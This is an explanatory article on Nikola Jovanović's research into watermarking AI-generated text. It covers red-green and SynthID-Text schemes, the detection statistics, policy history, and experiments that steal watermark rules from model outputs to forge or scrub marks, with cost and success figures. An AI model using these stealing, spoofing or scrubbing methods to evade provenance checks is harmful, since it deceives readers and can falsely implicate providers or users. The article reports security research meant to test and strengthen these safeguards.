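# Nikola Jovanović on what watermarking of AI text can offer provenance policy

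## How text watermarks work, and what governments and companies wanted from them in 2023

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a company puts into a language model's text as the model generates it, and that a detector can find with a secret key. Nikola Jovanović, a machine learning researcher, regards watermarks as the most promising way to detect text written by AI. In 2024 he thought they needed more research before anyone could deploy them on a large scale. He advised people to keep their expectations modest until then, but said a tool that is "better than nothing" is still useful.

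Jovanović did this work as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, in Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). According to his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Nikola Jovanovic 0001*, he was previously affiliated with Union University in Belgrade and worked mostly on privacy, fairness and reliability until watermarking became his main subject in 2024. The entry also lists him as one of twelve co-authors on COMPL-AI, a 2024 project that translated the EU's AI Act into technical benchmarks for language models. During an internship at Meta, he adapted the text method to images, as described in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025). In May 2026 his profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Nikola Jovanović*, still linked to his page at the lab, but this doesn't establish whether he still works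 there.

The evidence for his view consists of co-authored papers, a post on the lab's blog and a press interview. Jovanović himself made the remark about the most promising method, in MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, published in March 2024. His co-author Robin Staab made a harsher remark in the same article, that the best watermarks of the day fell short of what regulators required. In the paper behind the article, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev call themselves optimistic about watermarks and argue that other researchers had greatly overestimated how well the existing ones stood up to an adversary.

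### The red-green watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the red-green watermark, the target of most of the Zurich attacks, in 2023. It intervenes just before the random draw.

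Before drawing each token, the software takes the last few tokens of the text so far; how many it takes is called the context size. It turns them into a number, combines that number with the secret key, and feeds the result to a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The function splits the vocabulary in two, making a fixed share of the tokens, γ (gamma), "green" and the rest "red". The software then adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual. The split changes at each step because the preceding tokens change.

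The nudge is small. Setting δ to 0.9 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 2.5, which would raise the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to about 45%. The nudge has almost no effect when one token is nearly certain. A red token with a 99% chance of coming next still has a chance of about 98%. Text that leaves the model few choices therefore carries a weak watermark. Kirchenbauer's group also described a version that bans red tokens, and popular accounts, including MIT Technology Review's, tend to describe something close to it. Jovanović and colleagues describe that version as impractical because it damages the writing.

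To check a text, the detector cuts it into tokens again, uses the key to recompute the split at every position, and counts how many tokens are green. It needs the key but not the language model. Cutting the text again can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated, which happens often with images but rarely with text. When Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 passages from a Llama model, 99.5% of the tokens matched on average. Their detector counts a repeated phrase only once, since repetitions add no new evidence.

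The count then goes into a formula:

z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1−γ))

L is the length of the text in tokens, and γL is the number of green tokens expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around γL. So z measures how many standard deviations the count is above γL.

In a text of 200 tokens with γ at 0.25, an average of 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is about 6.5. This is well above the threshold of about 3.1, or 69 green tokens, at which a detector would wrongly flag one ordinary text in 1,000.

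Suppose someone rewrites part of the text without knowing which tokens are green. About a quarter of the replaced tokens will be green by chance, while the untouched ones stay at 45%. With half the tokens replaced, about 70 are green and z is about 3.3, which the detector barely catches. With 60% replaced, z drops to about 2.6 and the text passes as unmarked. But the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. Under the exact binomial test in the 2025 paper, the probability of getting 70 or more green tokens by chance is slightly over 1 in 1,000, so the detector would narrowly miss even the half-replaced text.

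This arithmetic uses the simplification that replacing one token does not change the splits of its neighbours. That is strictly true only when the context size is zero and the whole text uses the same green list. With a context size of one, each token also determines the split for the next token, so an untouched token keeps its mark only if the token before it is also untouched. The table compares the two cases for replacements scattered at random.

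| Share of tokens replaced | Green tokens and z, neighbours undisturbed | Green tokens and z, context size of one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90, z ≈ 6.5 | 90, z ≈ 6.5 |
| 30% | 78, z ≈ 4.6 | 70, z ≈ 3.2 |
| 50% | 70, z ≈ 3.3 | 60, z ≈ 1.6 |
| 60% | 66, z ≈ 2.6 | 56, z ≈ 1.0 |

A bigger context size makes this worse, but designers accept that because it also multiplies the number of different splits, which makes the secret rules harder for outsiders to work out. A watermark is easier to detect in a long essay than in a tweet-sized text, because the excess of green tokens grows faster with length than the random variation does. If the text had 1,000 tokens instead of 200, z would be about 5.8 in the simplified case even with 60% of the tokens replaced.

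### False accusations, forgeries and removals

The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector run on a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If 1,000 watermarked texts were mixed in and the detector caught them all, about half of the texts it flagged would still be human-written. Jovanović and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 1,000 as the loosest rate worth testing. They criticise much earlier work for evaluating watermarks at looser rates or by average scores, which may not reflect how people would use a detector in practice.

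Requiring a detector to make few false accusations makes the watermark easier to remove, unless the texts are long. To limit false accusations to one in a million, the detector in the example would need about 80 green tokens out of 200. Even in the simplified case, someone who replaced a little over a quarter of the text would usually bring the count below that threshold.

Watermarks are still attractive because the operator can choose in advance how often the detector will wrongly flag ordinary text. A secret key determines which tokens count as green. Since the author of an ordinary text doesn't know the key, the number of green tokens follows a known distribution whatever the author's style. Detectors that try to recognise AI prose by its style can't calculate their false positive rate this way. The guarantee doesn't cover people who deliberately try to trigger the detector, and it doesn't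 ensure that the detector will catch AI text.

Spoofing means producing text that the detector attributes to a model that did not write it. In the example above, a forger needs a believable text with 69 green tokens, where chance gives 50. A successful forger could publish abusive or dangerous material that appears to come from a particular company's model. Jovanović and colleagues point out that spoofing at scale makes the watermark worthless, because a positive result no longer shows where the text came from.

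The watermark described so far is zero-bit, meaning a detector can only determine whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a customer's identity number. Twenty bits are enough to tell a million accounts apart. A company could use such a mark to trace a fake review to the account that generated it, but a forger who could imprint another customer's number could frame that customer.

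Scrubbing is the opposite attack. The attacker rewrites watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it but the meaning stays the same. This would appeal to students hiding plagiarism and spammers hiding automated reviews.

Removing a watermark takes far fewer changes if the rewriter knows which tokens are green. The rewriter in the example didn't know, and had to replace more than half the text. Someone who did could swap 22 green tokens for red ones, 11% of the text, and bring the green count down to 68, just under the threshold (again assuming that neighbours stay undisturbed). The same knowledge would let a forger choose green tokens. Watermark stealing, the attack that the 2024 paper is named after, means inferring the secret rules approximately from a model's outputs, without the key. According to the paper, the attack can be used both to remove and to forge watermarks.

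### What Washington asked for in 2023

Jovanović and colleagues cite three policy developments as context for their paper. Leading companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, had pledged to deploy watermarks in their products. President Biden had called for standards in an executive order. The EU's AI Act was about to require marking.

The July 2023 pledges, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), did not include a promise to watermark text. The fifth commitment concerns only "audio or visual content", in both its heading and its details. A second round of pledges that September, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), used the same words. Some of the press reported otherwise. *AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content*, from the German broadcaster DW, included text in the list of what companies would mark, although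 the official it quoted spoke only of audio and visual content. The pledges therefore show that governments and companies had taken up the idea of watermarking, but not that any company had promised to watermark what its chatbot wrote.

Even for sound and pictures, the promise had broad exceptions. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, and only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed its marking method. A company could use watermarks, provenance data (a record of where a file came from), or both. The promise did not cover content that people could easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

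Within those limits, the companies agreed that the mark should identify the service or model that made the content, though it need not identify the user. Spoofing undermines this attribution. The companies also agreed to provide tools for checking whether a given item came from their systems. A public checking tool can help teachers and editors, but a forger can also use it to test drafts until one passes. Jovanović and colleagues consider attackers with access to such a tool, and they call this scenario somewhat realistic because Google DeepMind already claimed to offer similar checks for its image and music models.

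The commitment also calls for "robust" mechanisms without specifying what they should be robust against. It sets no false positive rate and names no attack that a mark must survive. A company could have met the wording with a mark that survived careless copying but failed against anyone who tried to remove it.

The second policy, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* of October 30, 2023, did cover text. It defined AI-generated content to include text, images, video and audio, according to the definitions RFG quotes, and described watermarking as embedding information in AI outputs to verify their authenticity or origin. The Department of Commerce was to write guidance on authenticating content and on watermarking, a plan quoted at the time in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* by Ben Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. The order applied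 mainly to the government rather than to private developers, according to the entry in the policy database AGORA, so it too left companies free to release chatbots without watermarks.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, by Executive Order 14148, as the White House informed Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). That left the EU's AI Act as the only one of the three policies in the 2024 paper with legal force. Its requirement to mark AI-generated content covers text.

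## Early 2024: text watermarks can be copied and removed cheaply

In 2023, published tests gave some reason for confidence in red-green watermarks. For *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) paid 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the mark, with prizes for the best. Their detector still found the mark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. People who rewrite a text tend to keep some of its phrases, and those phrases keep their green tokens. Even a slight excess of green tokens is detectable in a long text. If 30% of the tokens are green where chance would give 25%, the detector can flag the text after about 720 tokens at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

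In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 1,200 combinations of watermark and settings. A red-green watermark did best overall, and their detector usually needed only 50 to 60 tokens to find it. They called it "practical enough to be deployed today" for ordinary prose, though not for computer code. But they accepted a 2% false-positive rate and did not test spoofing.

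The graduate students knew their passages carried a mark but knew nothing about its rules. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered an attacker with a leaked key, who could steer a paraphrasing program away from green tokens and leave no trace of the mark. To prevent this, they proposed a context size large enough to keep outsiders from working out the rules.

But a larger context size also makes each edit more damaging to the mark, so researchers expected designers to have to choose between a small context size that resists scrubbing and a large one that resists spoofing. Kirchenbauer's group had a scheme called SelfHash that partly avoided this trade-off. It combines three preceding tokens with the candidate token itself so that editing one of a token's neighbours often leaves its colour unchanged. Many researchers considered it safe from spoofing.

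### Why the rules leak

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Jovanović and colleagues disputed that these schemes were ready. The key is secret, but it affects every answer the model gives. With a given key, the same context always produces the same green list, and tokens on that list appear in that context more often than in ordinary writing. In a single answer, chance variation in wording hides this excess. Over thousands of answers the variation averages out, and someone can estimate which tokens are green by comparing the answers with ordinary text.

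The estimate is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but a forger doesn't need a very good one. In the 200-token example from the previous section, 69 green tokens trigger the detector, so a forger can miss on almost two thirds of the 200. The provider can't simply remove the regularity that reveals the rules, because the detector relies on it too.

The researchers watermarked two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and collected 30,000 answers from each. At ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, 30,000 answers would have cost about $42. Using only around 10,000 answers gave nearly the same results. After paying once, an attacker can use a freely downloadable model to forge the watermark in any number of texts or remove it from them. In the main tests, the attacker knew what type of watermark the provider used but did not have the key, access to the detector, or unmarked text from the same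 model.

A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. That is a moderate standard of quality; an unfinished guide to making electronic music scored 7.

### Forged and scrubbed texts

In the main tests, 80–86% of attempts to spoof SelfHash on harmless prompts succeeded with Mistral-7B as the forging model. Success rates for three other forging models ranged from 55% to 95%. A stricter detector, which allowed one false alarm in a million instead of one in 1,000, only reduced Mistral's success rate to 64–79%.

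Harmful texts were no harder to forge, with success rates of 83% and 87%. The larger Llama model refused every harmful request in the test set, while Mistral refused only 4% of them. The attacker learned the mark from the Llama model's answers to harmless prompts and then put it on text that this model would not have written. In a separate test, the attacker reworded existing unmarked texts so that they carried the mark, and at least 74% of these attempts succeeded.

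Jovanović and colleagues tested scrubbing on texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, the case that earlier work had found safest. Dipper, a standard paraphrasing program, removed the SelfHash mark from 0–3% of them. When it also used the stolen rules to avoid green tokens, it removed the mark from 76–90%. Paraphrases counted only if an automatic similarity score indicated that they kept the meaning. ChatGPT, which paraphrased without the stolen rules, removed the mark from at most 20%.

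One published example is a story about children playing capture the flag. The original has a z of 29.9, far above the threshold of about 3.1. Dipper's paraphrase lowers it to 6.9, which the detector still catches easily. Paraphrasing with the stolen rules lowers it to 0.8, and the detector classifies the story as human-written. An ordinary paraphraser leaves some excess of green tokens, which the detector can find if the text is long enough. An attacker who knows roughly which tokens to avoid can remove that excess, so extra length no longer helps the detector.

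### The trade-off that failed

The researchers ran the same attacks on other red-green schemes. Unigram has a context size of zero, so it uses the same green list everywhere. Its designers had considered spoofing an insignificant threat. The original scheme uses one preceding token. A third variant, Sum, uses three, and the split changes if any of them changes. The table shows the range of success rates across two sets of prompts and both Llama models.

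| Watermark | Context size | Spoofing | Scrubbing, paraphraser alone | Scrubbing with stolen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 0 | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Original red-green | 1 | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 3 | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | 3 | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The old trade-off appears as long as the scrubber knows nothing about the rules. Sum is the hardest to spoof and by far the easiest to scrub. Its spoofing figures depend heavily on the forging model. Those in the table are for Mistral, and the three other models reached only 22–58%.

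The last column is evidence against the trade-off designers had expected, in which a scheme that was easier to spoof would at least be harder to scrub. Forgers and scrubbers need the same knowledge, so a scheme whose rules are easy to learn is vulnerable to both, and a smaller context size no longer ensures resistance to scrubbing. A larger context size doesn't solve the problem either, because an ordinary paraphraser removes Sum's mark most of the time. None of the four schemes resisted both attacks.

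### Who gets the blame

Forging a watermark damages provenance more than removing one, because a forged watermark looks like positive evidence against someone. Text whose watermark has been removed looks like any other unmarked text, and careful readers of detector results already know that a missing watermark proves little.

Forgery most directly harms the provider, which could be blamed for bomb-making instructions that its model would have refused to write. If the company keeps copies of everything its model writes, it could search them to clear its name, but the watermark would have caused the false accusation and done nothing to disprove it. Once people know that a mark can be copied, a company whose model did produce the text can also claim that somebody forged it.

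If a watermark encodes a customer's number, a forger could falsely implicate that customer. Jovanović and colleagues did not test this because none of their watermarks carried a message. The forger would have to reproduce that exact number, which may be harder than producing just any valid watermark.

### Closed detectors and changing keys

The forgers in the main tests could not check their texts against the detector. When the researchers gave them a detector that returned only yes or no, they could write five versions of each text and keep one that passed. Success against SelfHash rose to 98–100%. This is roughly the expected result, because five independent attempts with an 80% chance each would all fail only about once in 3,000 cases.

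A provider that offers a public checking tool could limit how often anyone queries it and watch for clusters of similar queries, as Piet and colleagues suggest. These measures should hinder an attacker who needs thousands of checks, but they would do less against a forger who has already stolen the watermark's rules and needs about five checks per text.

Piet and colleagues also reply that spoofing requires tens of thousands of answers from the model and that a provider can counter it by rotating keys. Jovanović and colleagues tested a version of this defence in which the model picked one of several keys at random for each answer. The forger still collected 30,000 answers in total, so it had fewer per key. With four keys, 68–73% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with a little over 80% with one key.

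Using many more keys creates other problems. According to concurrent research that the paper cites, a large pool of keys makes scrubbing easier, because the different green lists average out and reveal how the model would write without a watermark. Switching between keys at every token makes detection harder. If the detector counts a token as green whenever either of two keys makes it green, 44% of the tokens in ordinary text count as green, compared with 25% for one key.

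A provider could also retire each key after a while, though the experiment did not test this. The forger would then have to pay again for every new key. But the detector would have to keep accepting old keys to recognise older texts, so a forger could keep using a stolen key and claim that the text was written when that key was in use.

### How far the results reach

The researchers tested these attacks only in a laboratory, because they knew of no company that was using a text watermark at the time. A real provider might keep its type of watermark secret or notice an account that sends 30,000 queries.

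The success rate of forgery depends heavily on the conditions. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later ran the Zurich attack on a red-green watermark with only 10,000 answers, no knowledge of the watermark's settings and forged texts of 200 tokens. Just 6–19% of the forgeries passed, even with a detector that allowed one false alarm in 100. Their own improved attack reached 36–48%. These results are a reason not to treat 80% as a general success rate for forgery, though they also show that attacks are improving.

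The 2024 paper also left out distortion-free watermarks. These use the key to steer the random draw of each token but, averaged over all possible keys, leave every token's probability unchanged. Jovanović and colleagues thought such schemes might resist stealing, because their attack relies on detecting shifts in token frequencies. They also saw a possible weakness, since a real provider uses only one key or a few rather than averaging over all of them. Later work has partly extended the finding to these schemes. In *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025) forged one using a public detector that returned scores, while Zhang and colleagues found such watermarks easy to scrub but much harder to forge.

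### Jovanović's verdict

In March 2024, before the paper had gone through peer review, Jovanović told MIT Technology Review that watermarks were still the most promising method, and useful if "better than nothing". Staab made the harsher judgement about regulators' requirements. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the research, told the magazine that the work showed the need for caution in large-scale deployment.

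The Zurich experiments didn't compare watermarks with any other method, so they can't show that watermarks are the *most* promising one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did make that comparison. When only a small part of a long document came from the model, watermarks beat two detectors that look for traces of machine writing. The closest competitor was a database in which the provider stores everything its model writes. It did at least as well as the watermark when a program had paraphrased the whole text, but worse when someone had pasted a marked passage into a longer human-written text. These results give Jovanović's ranking some support, but nobody had stolen the watermark's rules in those tests.

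The "better than nothing" part is easiest to defend for the many people who never attack a watermark. Piet and colleagues concede that a sophisticated attacker can break any watermark, but point out that a student who cheats to save time is unlikely to go to that trouble. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that with a watermark, people have to make an effort to hide machine-written text, which was mostly undetectable before. They also mention uses where perhaps nobody is trying to hide anything, such as tracing how generated text spreads or keeping it out of the training data for future models. The stealing attack does not weaken this case, because text that people copy unchanged still carries its mark, and in the long texts the SelfHash mark usually survived a single round of ordinary paraphrasing.

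But removing a mark doesn't always take skill. Earlier research had found that an ordinary paraphraser removes most marks reasonably well from texts under 400 tokens, and in tests by Piet and colleagues, GPT-3.5 removed even the best watermark at least half the time. A student who asks a second chatbot to reword a short essay may remove the mark without knowing it was there. Stealing a watermark's rules does take skill, but only one person has to do it, and that person could offer the result to others as a service.

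Even if most users never tamper with watermarks, a single forger can make a company's model appear to have written a threat. A few forged texts hardly matter when estimating how much of the web is machine-written, and an imperfect watermark is clearly useful for that. But as evidence against a particular company, a watermark could be worse than having none, because it gives forgers a mark to copy.

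## Late 2024: tests of Google's deployed watermark, and how forgeries can be recognised

When Jovanović and his co-authors published their stealing attack in early 2024, they knew of no company watermarking text. That May, Google DeepMind (2024) announced a text version of its SynthID watermark for the Gemini app and website, warning that it "isn't a silver bullet". In October the company described the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* and released the code.

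Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.02% or less, which is within chance variation. On a smaller Google model, the watermark slowed text generation by less than 1%. These results answered the commercial worries about quality and speed. The paper lists stealing, spoofing and scrubbing as limitations and leaves them to further research.

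In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev called the deployment "a major milestone for watermarking research" in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, which reports the results of testing their own attacks on the watermark.

### How SynthID-Text works

Jovanović and colleagues describe SynthID-Text as a red-green watermark with a larger context size, tournament sampling and caching. The context size is four.

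Tournament sampling replaces the fixed boost for green tokens. The software draws a set of candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. For the first round, it uses the key and the context to assign every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet in further rounds, each with a new set of values, until one token is left. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would take over a billion candidates per token, but the software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. To check a text, the detector recomputes the values and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and slightly higher for marked text.

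Suppose that tokens with a value of 1 have half of the probability in some round. The winner of a pair has a value of 1 three quarters of the time, since only a pair of 0s prevents it. Each token with a value of 1 therefore becomes 1.5 times as likely, and every other token half as likely. These changes cancel out over all possible keys, but any single key still leaves a pattern for an attacker to learn. Because they cancel out, SynthID-Text in this form is one of the distortion-free watermarks that the stealing paper had left out.

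With caching, the software records which contexts it has already used in a response and switches the watermark off when one comes up again. Otherwise the watermark would bias the model's word choice in the same way every time a phrase was repeated, which can trap the model in a loop.

### Outsiders can tell whether a model is watermarked

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) showed in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that anyone who can query a model can usually find out whether it has a watermark. Designers of distortion-free watermarks had hoped that users would be unable to tell. The researchers built a separate test for each of three families of watermark.

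For red-green watermarks, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence begins with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but the digit has little effect on that preference. In a watermarked model, the digits are the context that determines which fruits are green, so changing them shifts the model's preference in the same way whatever the opening phrase. With ten openings, nine digits and 100 repetitions of each combination, the test takes at least 9,000 short answers. The researchers estimated that this would cost under $3 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

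Watermarks in the second family draw their randomness from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place in it for each answer. The same prompt with the same starting place always gives the same answer. If the list has 256 entries, 1,000 requests to continue "This is the story of" should produce only about 251 different texts, whereas an unmarked model would produce 1,000. The third family uses caching, so the tester compares the model's choices in new contexts with its choices in contexts where caching has already switched the watermark off. The test for the second family costs about 30 cents, and the test for the third costs about 10 cents.

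The researchers tried the tests on seven downloadable models. On average, each test responded only to its own family of watermark, although the red-green test failed to detect the watermark in two of eight settings on Qwen2-7B. They found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro.

After Google released SynthID-Text, the red-green test detected it too, in a local copy of Google's Gemma model. For this test, the tester has to work out the exact context size, because caching switches the watermark off when a context repeats, which happens if the row of digits is too long. Jovanović and colleagues found no reliable sign of a watermark in Gemini 1.5 through its API, the interface for software developers. This agreed with Google's statements at the time that only the app and the website had one. The researchers didn't test the app or the website, which are unsuitable for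 thousands of similar prompts.

A company therefore can't count on keeping a watermark's existence secret. Someone can check that a model has a watermark before trying to steal its rules, or look for a model without one to produce unmarked text.

Although the researchers don't propose it, a regulator could use the same tests to check whether a company watermarks its text, without asking for the key or relying on the company's word. A positive result would be good evidence that a watermark exists, but not that the company's detector works or that the watermark survives editing. A negative result would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the company might use a new kind of watermark that none of the tests cover.

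### Harder to forge, easier to remove

For the attacks, Jovanović and colleagues applied SynthID-Text to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, adding the watermark's components one at a time. The attacker again learned from 30,000 watermarked answers, and forgeries had to meet the same standards as in the earlier experiments. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens.

| Watermark | Spoofing success | Scrubbing success, ordinary paraphraser |
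|---|---|---|
| Earlier red-green scheme | 82% | 26% |
| With a larger context size | 15% | over 90% |
| With tournament sampling added | 9% | over 90% |
| With caching added (SynthID-Text) | 4% | over 90% |
| SynthID-Text, attacker has 90,000 answers | 15% | – |
| SynthID-Text, 90,000 answers, trained detector | 5% | – |

The larger context size accounted for most of the difference. The post says the earlier scheme used three preceding tokens, but the post's figures fit those the stealing paper gave for the one-token version, so the increase to four may have been from one token, not three.

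Tournament sampling probably makes spoofing harder because the attack assumes that all green tokens get the same boost. When the researchers added it directly to the earlier scheme, spoofing success fell from 82% to 30%. Caching leaves some of the attacker's sample text unmarked, so the attacker has less to learn from. Tripling the number of answers to 90,000 cancelled out the effect of both, and at the prices in the stealing paper, that many answers would have cost only about $126.

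The last row of the table is for an optional detector, called the Bayesian detector, that Google trains on examples. It learns from human writing and from one model's marked answers, so it responds partly to that model's style, which a forger using a different model won't match. But a trained detector no longer gives the strict control over false positives that makes watermarks attractive. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, avoids the Bayesian detector in its tests of SynthID-Text, noting that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation.

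By contrast, SynthID-Text was easier to scrub than SelfHash. In texts averaging 1,000 tokens, the paraphrasing program Dipper removed the SynthID-Text mark from over 90% without any stolen rules and from close to 100% with them. It had removed the SelfHash mark from only 2% of texts of that length.

The larger context size is again the main reason, since each edit disturbs more of the tokens that follow. If a rewriter replaces 30% of the tokens at random, about 49% of tokens keep their mark when the context size is one, but only 17% when it is four. Google's experiments had already suggested this, but Google didn't check the quality of the paraphrases or measure performance at a low false positive rate.

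These results come from one fairly small model run on the researchers' own machines with the default settings from Google's paper, and Gemini may behave differently. The researchers also didn't adapt the stealing attack to tournament sampling, so the 4% figure is for one unadapted attack, and a better one could do more damage. In the post, they ask whether distillation would work, where the forger trains their own model on marked text until it picks up the mark. An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, have since used small Llama models to forge watermarks this way, including sampling-based watermarks, the type SynthID-Text belongs to.

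### Forgers leave traces

Even a forgery that passes the detector can differ from genuine marked text. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a forger has only seen a sample of marked text. The company's own software has the key, so it can identify the green tokens in every phrase. The forger has a good idea which tokens are green in phrases that were common in the sample, but has to guess in rare ones. Green tokens in a forged text therefore turn up more often in common phrases than in unusual ones.

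To test a suspicious text, the provider calculates the correlation between whether each token is green and how common the phrase around it is in a large collection of web text. Genuine text usually has a negative correlation, because in very common phrases the model often has only one sensible next word and the watermark can't influence the choice. To allow for this, the provider gives its model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text, has it write a watermarked continuation of the same length, and compares the two correlations. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the text is probably a forgery.

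The test needs a lot of text. The researchers set it to misjudge 1% of genuine texts as forgeries and tried it on red-green watermarks with context sizes from one to three. Depending on the watermark, it detected 16–62% of the texts forged by stealing at 500 tokens, 37–93% at 1,000 tokens, and at least 91% at 3,000. It did about as well against forgers who used distillation. More training data helped those forgers only a little. At a stricter setting, nine times as much data lowered the detection rate at 1,000 tokens from 94% to 87%.

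Jovanović and colleagues then ran the test on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. It again caught most forgeries when the text was long enough, at rates similar to the earlier schemes, and rarely flagged genuine text as forged.

A provider can pool several texts from the same source, so seven forgeries of 450 tokens each would be enough for a reliable answer. The test is therefore useful against someone who floods a website with reviews that carry a forged Gemini watermark, but much less useful to a company facing a single forged threat a few paragraphs long.

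Some forgers would also escape it because they don't need to learn the watermark. They could change a few words in a genuine Gemini answer, perhaps inserting "not" in the right place, query the watermarked model at every step of writing the forgery, or obtain the key. Gloaguen and colleagues also suspect that a forger who chose queries to fill gaps in their knowledge of the watermark might leave fewer traces.

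The test requires the secret key and, in its stronger form, the model. Unless the provider gives an outsider access to both, the provider itself would decide whether a watermark that implicates it is genuine.

### How far to trust a positive result

Suppose a harmful text appears online, and the only two possibilities are that a company's model wrote it or that somebody forged the watermark. Before anyone runs the detector, both seem equally likely. Assume that the detector finds the mark in 99% of genuine texts, and let s be the share of forgeries that fool it. If the detector finds a mark, the probability that the text is genuine is:

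0.99 / (0.99 + s)

The second column of the table gives the result for three of the spoofing rates from the experiments. The third column assumes that the forger makes five versions and publishes one that passes.

| Spoofing success per attempt | Chance that a flagged text is genuine, one attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 50% |
| 15% | 87% | 64% |
| 4% | 96% | 84% |

If forgeries succeed 80% of the time, as in the early 2024 attacks, a positive result hardly changes the odds that a text is genuine. If the success rate is 4%, a positive result is strong evidence, though well short of certainty. For SynthID-Text, the strength of this evidence depends on whether the forger can try again. After 25 attempts at 4% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, and the probability that the flagged text is genuine drops to 61%. But the forger has to know which version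 passed, which requires access to a detector.

The starting odds matter just as much. If the text contains instructions that the company's model almost always refuses to write, forgery might seem ten times as likely as a genuine answer before testing. Even if only 4% of forgeries pass the watermark test, a positive result then means the text is only 71% likely to be genuine. A separate test for forgeries can raise that probability. With even starting odds and 80% of forgeries passing the watermark test, a text that also passes a forgery test which catches half of all forgeries is about 71% likely to be genuine, up from 55%.

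The detection rate of 99% only makes sense for text that nobody has rewritten, since the SynthID-Text detector missed over 90% of paraphrased texts.

### SynthID-Text since 2024

Later research has mostly confirmed that the mark is fragile. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five marked texts with Google's Gemma 2 model. The detector recognised four, none by a wide margin, and recognised none after GPT-4o paraphrased or summarised them. Five texts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the Zurich figures. According to the trade publication PPC Land, research from August 2025 found that translating a text into another language and back also weakens the mark considerably. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, proved that an attacker can exploit the detector's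 simple averaging of values by adding tournament rounds.

Google has nevertheless extended the watermark beyond the Gemini app, though customers have had trouble finding out where. In 2026 a developer who needed to comply with the EU's marking rules asked on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. One respondent first said that text from the API had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. In August the same respondent corrected this, saying that text from both the API and Google's AI Studio carries SynthID. Google doesn't publish when it began marking each model's text, but the Zurich tests found no watermark in the API's text in 2024, so Google probably began marking it later. A similar test could have answered the developer's question without Google's help.

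Checking an individual text is harder. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page describes public verification tools that accept images, video and audio. A later reply in the forum thread confirmed that no public tool can check text from Google's hosted models, and that the detector Google released works only for people who run a model with their own keys. This keeps forgers from testing their drafts, which the calculation above suggests is valuable, but it also means that a teacher or editor who suspects Gemini wrote a text can't check for the watermark.

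## 2025 and 2026: open-weight models and the EU duty to mark AI text

Google can watermark Gemini's text because Gemini runs on Google's servers, where users can't change the software that picks each token. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user controls that software. Boosting the green tokens is a separate step from running the model, so the user can leave it out.

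In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) warned that if open models become as good as closed ones, the watermarks on closed models will become less effective too. People who want unmarked text could use an open model instead of removing a watermark.

### Putting the mark into the model

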